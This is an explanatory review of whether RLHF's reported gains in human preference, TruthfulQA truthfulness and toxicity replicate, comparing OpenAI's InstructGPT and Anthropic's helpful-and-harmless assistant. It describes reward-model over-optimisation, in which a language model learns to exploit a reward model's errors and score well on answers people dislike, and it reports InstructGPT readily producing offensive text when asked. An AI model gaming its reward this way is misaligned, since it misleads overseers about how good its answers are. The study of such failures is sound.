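# Do RLHF's gains in preference, truthfulness and toxicity replicate across laboratories and model sizes?

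## What was claimed, how RLHF works and what would count as replication

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. A base model can continue a document fluently, but it has not been trained to answer questions helpfully, truthfully or politely. People then compare answers and mark which they like better. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text, and by 2022 on general-purpose assistants.

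Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave the best-known account of RLHF's effects in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They tuned the company's GPT-3 model at three sizes and called the result InstructGPT. They reported that people preferred its answers to GPT-3's, even when the GPT-3 model was more than a hundred times larger, and that it was more truthful and less toxic, meaning that it produced less rude or hateful text. They claimed only a small improvement in toxicity, seen when the prompt asked for respectful language.

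Other researchers have since repeated the claims with fewer qualifications. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) cites the OpenAI work as having shown that RLHF makes models more helpful, less harmful and more honest than base models. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the method, opens by crediting it with mitigating toxicity and hallucinations. These summaries are defensible as shorthand, but OpenAI did not measure honesty. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had no way to compare a model's statements with its beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true. More importantly, the summaries attribute to RLHF in general a result from one company, one family of base models and one pool of about forty hired judges. The result may hold generally, but finding out requires knowing what the training does and what the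 scores mean.

### The training pipeline

OpenAI's procedure had three stages, and most later work follows it in outline. In the first, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they wrote themselves and some of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, without any explicit account of what made them good. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chaudhari and colleagues contrast it with RLHF, which tries to infer the goal behind people's choices and then optimises for it.

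To infer that goal, OpenAI showed its contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons; a ranking of nine yields 36. The comparisons train a reward model, which is a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible:

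$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\; E_D\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* is the answer the judge preferred and *b* is the one the judge rejected. *D* is the set of human comparisons, and *E_D* is the average over that set. *r_θ(x, a)* and *r_θ(x, b)* are the reward model's scores for the two answers, where *θ* stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A ranking of *K* answers has *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and the fraction in front divides by that number. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

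The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between two hidden scores. Equal scores imply a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the implied chance is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. DeepMind's researchers used reward models of the same form for their Sparrow assistant, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

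Because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores, adding a constant to every score does not change it, and raw reward scores from two laboratories cannot be meaningfully compared. The loss also does not depend on why a judge preferred an answer, so an answer that only sounded right to a judge who did not check it counts as much as one that was right.

In the last stage the SFT model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward higher scores. OpenAI maximised this objective:

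$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{RL}_\phi}}\Big( r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)} \Big) + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}} \log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)$$

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. *π^RL_φ(y | x)* is the probability that the model in training, with parameters *φ*, gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *π^SFT(y | x)* is the probability under a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first average is over prompts and the answers the model in training gives them. *β* sets the strength of the KL penalty. *D_pretrain* is ordinary text of the kind the base model learned from, and *γ* sets the weight of this text. In the *D_pretrain* term, *x* is a passage, not a prompt.

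The penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model. If training makes an answer ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the penalty for that answer is 2.3 *β*, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. The log ratio, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reward model was trained on answers much like those of the SFT model and can be badly wrong about very different ones. When the penalty is weak, training tends to find strange answers that score well but that people dislike, which is called over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues also saw scores fall on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation during RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax. The *γ* term mixes ordinary text into the training, which recovered most of that loss. In the InstructGPT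 results, "RLHF" therefore usually means RLHF with the *γ* term included.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does the maximising. It samples answers, estimates how much better or worse than expected each choice turned out, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, a large adjustment can wreck the policy, so PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move outside the band in one update. Clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model.

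Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or PPO. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the known best policy for the KL-penalised objective, which for any reward is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. A gain from DPO supports the idea that preference data help, but it does not test the PPO recipe.

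### Measuring preference

Reports usually state the preference claim as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges choose one model's answer over another's. A win rate means nothing without its opponent, and percentages from different match-ups do not add. Many researchers therefore convert them to Elo differences, on the rating scale that chess players use:

$$\Delta_{Elo} = 400 \cdot \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

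where *p* is the win rate. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, so the odds are 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, and the difference is about 301 points. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time. The odds there are 1.33 and the difference is only 49 points. At 50% it is zero.

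In both Elo ratings and reward model scores, a gap represents the log odds of a preference. Elo uses base-ten logarithms multiplied by 400, while the reward model uses natural logarithms, so Bai and colleagues can convert a one-point gap in their reward model's score into roughly 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of ten). Both also assume that a model's strength can be measured on a single scale. If one model leads a second by 301 Elo points and the second leads a third by 49, the first should lead the third by 350 and beat it about 88% of the time. This prediction can fail if judges reward length in one pairing and accuracy in another.

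The choice of baseline can affect the measured lead as much as the training does. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 shrinks from 301 points to about 156, a 71% win rate, when GPT-3 is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

### Measuring truthfulness

Most reports measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to invite popular falsehoods, such as what happens if you smash a mirror or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the main version, the model writes a free answer and a human grades it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "I have no comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also grade whether answers are informative. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 20% of the questions truthfully. A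 prompt that told it to avoid common myths and to decline when unsure raised that to 58%, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. A human participant gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions and answers that were both truthful and informative to 87%.

Hand grading is slow, so they also trained a GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, to do it. It agreed with the human verdict on 90–96% of answers in their main test, but it had trouble with long or qualified answers. This flaw matters here because Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

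The multiple-choice versions avoid grading. In MC1, each question comes with one correct answer and several incorrect ones, and the model's choice is the answer it assigns the highest probability. Another version measures the total probability the model gives to the true answers as a share of the total it gives to all the answers, true and false. Neither requires the model to write anything, so a gain on MC1 is a different finding from a gain on free answers. Bai and colleagues reported MC1, while Ouyang and colleagues had people grade free answers.

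TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions can also be answered without reading them. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. Many of the wrong options paraphrase one another, which makes the right one stand out. The benchmark's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar form. Nearly all the models they tried scored higher on the new version, which would be surprising if they had been relying on the extra options. Past results are therefore probably sound, but future models could still exploit the flaw.

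In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the largest base models were generally the least truthful. This finding shaped how people interpreted RLHF's effect on truthfulness. They reported these percentages for GPT-3's free-form answers.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
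| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

Their explanation was that larger models learn human misconceptions better, along with everything else. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into plain trivia, the larger models did better, which fits that explanation. But the last column is nearly flat above the smallest size. Much of the small models' apparent truthfulness came from saying little of substance. The questions were also hard for GPT-3 by design, since 437 of the 817 were left after a filter removed those the 175-billion-parameter model answered correctly. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that more recent base models seem to improve with size instead.

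### Measuring toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for the model under test to continue. They drew 25 continuations per prompt and reported the average toxicity score of the worst continuation and the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-3 that share was 50% even on prompts that were not themselves toxic. With 25 continuations per prompt, fewer than 3% of single continuations would have to be toxic to produce that figure, if every prompt carried the same risk. Other laboratories used the prompts differently. Google's researchers, in *GLaM* (2021), compared the toxicity of continuations with the toxicity of the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues drew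 prompts evenly across toxicity levels, which gave them a larger share of toxic prompts. Absolute numbers from different reports are therefore rarely comparable.

The scores come from Perspective API, a classifier that Google built for moderating online comments. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone would probably leave the discussion. The service returns a number from 0 to 1, which Gehman and colleagues treat as a probability, calling text toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. A score of 0.9 therefore means that readers would very likely find the text toxic, not that the text is extreme. On small samples, Gehman and colleagues agreed with the classifier on 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of model-written ones. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate toxicity in text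 that mentions minority groups or uses African American English.

*ToxiGen* covers prejudice expressed without swearing, which classifiers attuned to swearing tend to miss. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half hateful and half benign, of which 98.2% contain no slur or profanity. They made the dataset to train and test toxicity classifiers, but laboratories later used it to test language models, prompting a model with ToxiGen statements and running a classifier over its replies. A model that has learned to avoid crude language could do well on RealToxicityPrompts and still produce the kind of prejudice that ToxiGen targets.

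### Kinds of replication and two baselines

A direct reproduction repeats an experiment with the same data and method. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different data, models or measures. A reanalysis re-examines existing data, as Turner did with the TruthfulQA answer options. Toxicity results are already hard to reproduce directly because Perspective's scores have shifted over the years. This will become harder when the service ends; Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.

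Most of what laboratories have published on RLHF is conceptual replication. No outsider could rerun InstructGPT, because OpenAI kept its customers' prompts, its comparison data and GPT-3 private. Anthropic used its own base models and a different training procedure. Bai and colleagues had no SFT stage, added separate data on harmful requests and did not mix ordinary text into the reinforcement learning. OpenAI screened the contractors who judged its models' outputs and gave them detailed instructions, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and they agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. In both cases, the company that trained the model also hired the judges and chose the models it was compared with.

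If a gain survives all these changes, it probably does not depend on any one feature of the original setup, which is more informative than getting the same result by rerunning OpenAI's code. A failure is harder to interpret. The original result may have been a fluke, or the failure may be due to the new data, the new judges or a smaller model, and a conceptual replication alone seldom shows which.

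The choice of baseline matters even more. A finished assistant differs from its base model by everything in post-training, including SFT, RLHF and any safety tuning. The effect of RLHF itself is the difference between the model after RLHF and the same model after SFT alone. Ouyang and colleagues reported both baselines, but many later reports compare only with the base model. The claim in Srikantha and colleagues relies on this kind of comparison, as does the observation in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that chat models score well above base models of similar general ability.

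The two comparisons can give very different results. Anthropic trained an early model, without human comparisons, to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Lin and colleagues report that this training alone made the model more truthful than the original GPT-3 and, on multiple-choice questions, reversed the decline in truthfulness with size at the largest scales. Without that training, the same model became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. So if a company publishes only the scores of its base model and its assistant, the difference between them reflects the combined effect of all post-training. RLHF could account for most of that difference or very little of it, or its effect could be negative.

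## OpenAI's InstructGPT: the original results at three model sizes

Ouyang and colleagues tested their SFT models alongside GPT-3 and the final RLHF models, so their results show roughly how much each stage of training contributed. RLHF accounts for more than half of the gain in preference but very little of the fall in toxicity. On one measure of truthfulness, the SFT models did better than the RLHF models.

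### Design

The researchers tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, following a method OpenAI had used in 2020 to train summarisation models. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI supplied the training data and did the main evaluations. The SFT stage used 12,725 prompts, almost 90% of them written by contractors. The reward model used 33,207 prompts, about 80% from customers, and the PPO stage used 31,144, all from customers. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing such as stories or advertisements. More than 96% of the data was in English.

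A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all three language models, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. This makes the comparison between sizes cleaner, since only the language model changes. The comparison between SFT and RLHF is a little less clean, because the SFT models in the results were trained for 16 passes over the example answers, whereas PPO started from separate models trained for two passes with some ordinary text mixed in. The researchers tried several starting models and found that the choice made little difference.

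OpenAI trained each size both with and without ordinary text mixed into the PPO stage, and "InstructGPT" refers to the version with it. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, described the process as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

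OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the judges later applied. This difference matters most for the toxicity results.

### Preference

The judges compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71 ± 4% of the time (95% confidence intervals). Two of the researchers spent an hour each searching for that prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

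Training affected human preferences much more than model size did. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4 ± 2% of the time, a lead of 176 Elo points. Its lead was 301 points over plain GPT-3 and 156 over prompted GPT-3. If one scale fits all three comparisons, SFT accounts for about 125 of the 301 points and RLHF for the other 176, or just under 60%. Prompting GPT-3 added about 145 points without any training. This arithmetic puts prompted GPT-3 slightly above the SFT model, while the judges ranked it below, but the difference is within the margins of error. A large part of the headline 85% win rate comes from comparing InstructGPT with a model that nobody had tuned or prompted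 to follow instructions.

The remaining gain does not seem to depend on the particular judges. A second group of contractors, who had not been screened and had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose judgements they were trained on. The results also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which might have favoured the older model, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on them.

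However, all of these checks drew on a narrow range of people and prompts. The second group came from the same two vendors as the first, and the prompts came from users of OpenAI's own service. Only 19 contractors answered a demographic survey, of whom three-quarters were under 35 and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and the T0 model 79 ± 4%. The SFT model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts, also clearly beat both. Much of the SFT gain therefore probably came from using examples that resembled customers' requests, not just from instruction training in general. A laboratory with a weaker SFT stage could report a larger gain from RLHF even if its RLHF was no better.

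### Mixing in ordinary text

To reduce the alignment tax, the researchers mixed in eight passages of GPT-3's original training text for every answer scored during reinforcement learning. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. Scores on the two reading tests and on translation measure overlap with reference answers. Higher is better for all scores in the table.

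| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence, % correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With the added pretraining text, InstructGPT surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered less of its lost performance when prompts had no worked examples. On DROP without them, InstructGPT scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. The SFT model had already dropped to 15.8, so this part of the alignment tax did not come from reinforcement learning.

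On the smallest model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its normal value instead of adding text did not remove the losses on DROP and SQuAD, and the reward fell sharply. Adding text, by contrast, made little difference to the judges' preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues warned that it might bring back unwanted behaviour present in the original data, and the truthfulness scores give some reason to think that it did.

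### Truthfulness

Human graders found that InstructGPT made small but significant gains over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA in the share of answers that were both true and informative. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The models did not need an instruction to be truthful, and the gain shrank by only a couple of percentage points on questions that had not been selected to fool GPT-3.

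Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvement small. In the introduction to the version they published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022, they write only "more often".

The stronger wording fits the automatic scores better. OpenAI's first release, in January 2022, relied on the automatic judge for TruthfulQA, and its scores remain in an appendix to the longer paper. These are the percentages of answers that were both true and informative with the ordinary question-and-answer prompt.

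| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

These scores are too high for the tuned models. In February 2022 Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created TruthfulQA, asked people to rate a random subset of InstructGPT's answers, and the result was lower than the figure OpenAI had reported in January. Hilton had also worked on InstructGPT. They suggested that the automatic judge was responding to the style of the answers rather than their content. InstructGPT's answers were long and usually mentioned some concrete claim, which made them look informative. They also contained many caveats, which tended to accompany true answers in the judge's training data. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Lin for pointing out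 that the automatic metrics overstated the gains.

The hedging sometimes made answers worse. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that no one could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Evans and colleagues counted such an answer as false if the factors it listed did not explain why the question was hard.

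The table cannot show how large the gain was, but its pattern is still somewhat useful. SFT barely changed the largest model's score, so any improvement in that model probably came from RLHF. Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the gain at 1.3 billion parameters and much less of it at 175 billion, which would help explain why the smallest InstructGPT failed to beat GPT-3 with human graders. This reading is tentative, because PPO may also have produced more of the long, hedged answers that the automatic judge overrated.

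Even with the lower human ratings, Evans and colleagues described the improvements from OpenAI's InstructGPT and WebGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to search the web, as large. They were more cautious about the effect of model size. Larger InstructGPT models did better on the multiple-choice version, reversing the trend in GPT-3, but only three sizes were available and scores rose only slowly with size. If InstructGPT's gains continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, about half the estimated human score. They expected actual progress to be faster.

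The researchers also measured truthfulness on tasks such as summarising, in which the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. These tasks made up about 12% of the test prompts. Across all model sizes combined, contractors found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The SFT models made things up even less often. In its January announcement OpenAI gave rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for SFT. Post-training as a whole therefore cut the rate by more than half, but InstructGPT's rate was more than twice that of SFT. Answer length may explain the difference. The example answers that contractors wrote to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that imitates short answers has less room to make things up. OpenAI did not report a comparison at equal length, so it is hard to know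 whether RLHF made the models more prone to invention or only made their answers longer.

### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts under three conditions: with no instruction, with a prompt beginning "Complete the following sentence in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and with a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives the average Perspective score, where lower means less toxic.

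| Instruction | Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 billion | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.228 |
| None | 6 billion | 0.229 | 0.211 | 0.227 |
| None | 175 billion | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 1.3 billion | 0.211 | 0.196 | 0.179 |
| Be respectful | 6 billion | 0.232 | 0.196 | 0.204 |
| Be respectful | 175 billion | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 1.3 billion | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.263 |
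| Be offensive | 6 billion | 0.261 | 0.250 | 0.512 |
| Be offensive | 175 billion | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, though the largest model's average toxicity score was only about 16% lower. Without that instruction, InstructGPT had no advantage at any size. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, and at 6 billion parameters its toxicity score was nearly twice as high. The smallest model changed little, perhaps because it was worse at following the instruction.

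InstructGPT seems to have been following instructions more than avoiding toxic text. GPT-3 mostly ignored the request to be respectful, whereas InstructGPT followed both that request and the opposite one. One would expect this, because the contractors had put helpfulness first during training. The researchers wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that the models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

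Under the respectful instruction, most of the improvement came from SFT. At 175 billion parameters, SFT lowered the toxicity score from 0.233 to 0.199, and InstructGPT reached 0.196. At 6 billion, InstructGPT was slightly more toxic than the SFT model. Human raters also assessed the largest models' continuations of 1,729 prompts. Their ratings supported the main findings, and they too judged the SFT model the least toxic. But they found its continuations the least natural and liked them least, and the researchers suspected that many were very short or broken. RLHF may therefore have improved the continuations while keeping toxicity low, rather than reducing toxicity itself.

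Contractors checked responses to customers' own prompts for sexual or violent content, encouragement of abuse and insults to protected groups. OpenAI reported in a footnote to its announcement that InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in this test, because such content was equally rare from both. The evidence for lower toxicity therefore comes from tests that used prompts chosen to include many toxic ones, plus an instruction that ordinary users would seldom type.

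Bias did not improve significantly either. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two. If one sentence gets a share *p* of the probability, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split gives 1 bit of entropy, and a split of 79 to 21 gives about 0.74. On Winogender, which covers gender and occupations, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes, they averaged 0.410 and 0.413. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its scores to 0.696 on Winogender and 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, which counts as more bias. The researchers thought the instruction had made the model more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotyped, so the drop may reflect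 confidence more than prejudice.

### The models on OpenAI's API

Outsiders who wanted to check these results used the models that OpenAI sold through its API. In the January announcement, OpenAI said that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on the API. It added in a footnote that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method".

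Many people missed the difference. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) corrects an earlier essay that had named RLHF in its title as the cause of text-davinci-002's very high confidence in a few particular answers. Neither that model nor its predecessor, text-davinci-001, was trained with RLHF as the InstructGPT paper describes it. Evans and colleagues also wrote that InstructGPT was available on the API, although OpenAI's researchers had supplied them with model outputs for their own tests.

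OpenAI later called the other method "FeedME" in an index of its models. This was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. It had no PPO stage and no reward model to maximise. However, according to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT team's leaders, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, and some of those could have been RLHF models.

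Outside tests of text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 are therefore evidence about imitating selected answers, and their results can't be attributed directly to PPO. OpenAI did use PPO with a reward model to train text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both belonged to the newer GPT-3.5 series, so they differ from the original GPT-3 in their base model as well as their training.

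## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant: results from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Anthropic's researchers tested RLHF over a far wider range of model sizes than OpenAI had, using different data and judges. Crowdworkers preferred the tuned models at both small and large sizes. TruthfulQA scores improved only in the larger models, and harmful output fell partly because models refused to engage.

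### Anthropic's version of RLHF

Bai and colleagues trained seven models, each about four times the size of the one before. Instead of an SFT stage, they used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. They recorded the probabilities that a prompted 52-billion-parameter model assigned to its 50 most likely next tokens, then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt. They considered this closer to prompting than to fine-tuning.

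Anthropic's reward models also ran up to 52 billion parameters, whereas OpenAI had used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout. The KL penalty was very weak. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reached a tenth of a reward point, and the researchers suspected it was unnecessary.

Crowdworkers supplied the comparisons by chatting with the models, which offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply. Anthropic collected the data in three rounds.

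| Models that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Context-distilled model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, retrained about once a week | 22,000 | none |

In rejection sampling, a model generates several replies, usually 16 here, and the reward model selects which to show. During the last round, which took about five weeks, the researchers trained a new reward model about once a week on all the data so far, used it to train a new assistant, and gave that assistant to the crowdworkers. They called this online training. Most of their published results come from models trained only on data from the first two rounds.

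When Anthropic first reviewed its contributors, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic chose whom to keep by how well they wrote and did not check how often their choices agreed with anyone else's. It released the comparisons, so outsiders could train models on them and look for faults, as *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) did.

### Preference across sizes

Crowdworkers compared the models by talking to two at once, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo scores. RLHF improved even models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest. This surprised the researchers because almost all the comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, and the reward model had seen little text like a small model's. The scores of the RLHF models and the context-distilled models formed roughly parallel lines when plotted against model size, so RLHF added a similar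 number of points across the range. Bai and colleagues judged that RLHF had a far larger effect than simply making models bigger, which agrees with OpenAI's finding.

Anthropic had already trained the baseline model to act as if well prompted, so the gain does not come from comparing an assistant with a raw text predictor. The gain is still not comparable with InstructGPT's 176-point lead over SFT, because Anthropic's RLHF also had to produce whatever improvements OpenAI had already gotten from SFT.

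Adding data from later rounds of collection helped further. To check that the gain did not come only from having more data, Anthropic trained two 52-billion-parameter models for helpfulness with identical settings. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the first round, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on data from all three rounds.

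Two features of the method probably inflate the scores. The judges came from the same pool as the people who supplied the training data, and Anthropic excluded comparisons in which a worker was unsure which reply was better. If a fifth of all comparisons were near-ties, splitting them evenly between the two sides would lower a 70% win rate among the rest to 66% overall.

To compare its models with professional writers, Anthropic asked the writers to compose near-ideal exchanges, had its models write 17 replies to each of the same prompts, and showed crowdworkers the reply that its own reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time (a lead of 42 Elo points) and a model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time (7 points), which would put the helpful and harmless model 35 points ahead of the other. Yet when crowdworkers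 talked to the two models and judged helpfulness alone, they preferred the one trained only for helpfulness. The researchers attributed this difference to the writers' prompts, which were unlike crowdworkers' usual conversations. They called many of these prompts "softball questions" and expected their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant.

### When the reward model and people disagree

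During training, the reward rose in a regular way as each model moved away from its starting point:

$$r(\pi) - r(\pi_0) \approx c\,\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Here *π₀* is the model before RLHF, *π* is the model during training, *r* is the average reward model score, *D_KL* is the KL divergence between the two models and *c* is a constant. Doubling the gain in reward therefore requires four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size δ to the initial model. The divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so the change raises it in proportion to δ². The reward is not yet at a maximum, so it changes in proportion to δ. When they used the same reward models to train and score every model size, *c* was roughly the same across sizes.

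But this pattern is in the reward model's scores, which became less reliable as they rose. To measure over-optimisation, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the language models with one and used the other only to check the results. The two reward models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit that reward model's errors. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The test could easily miss a problem, since two reward models trained on choices by the same workers can share the same errors.

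As a more direct check, crowdworkers compared versions of the final assistant saved at different points in training. The assistant improved, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. A good part of the gap arose because the two methods used different conversations. The reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers talked with the models under test from the start. When the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, its estimate came much closer to the human one.

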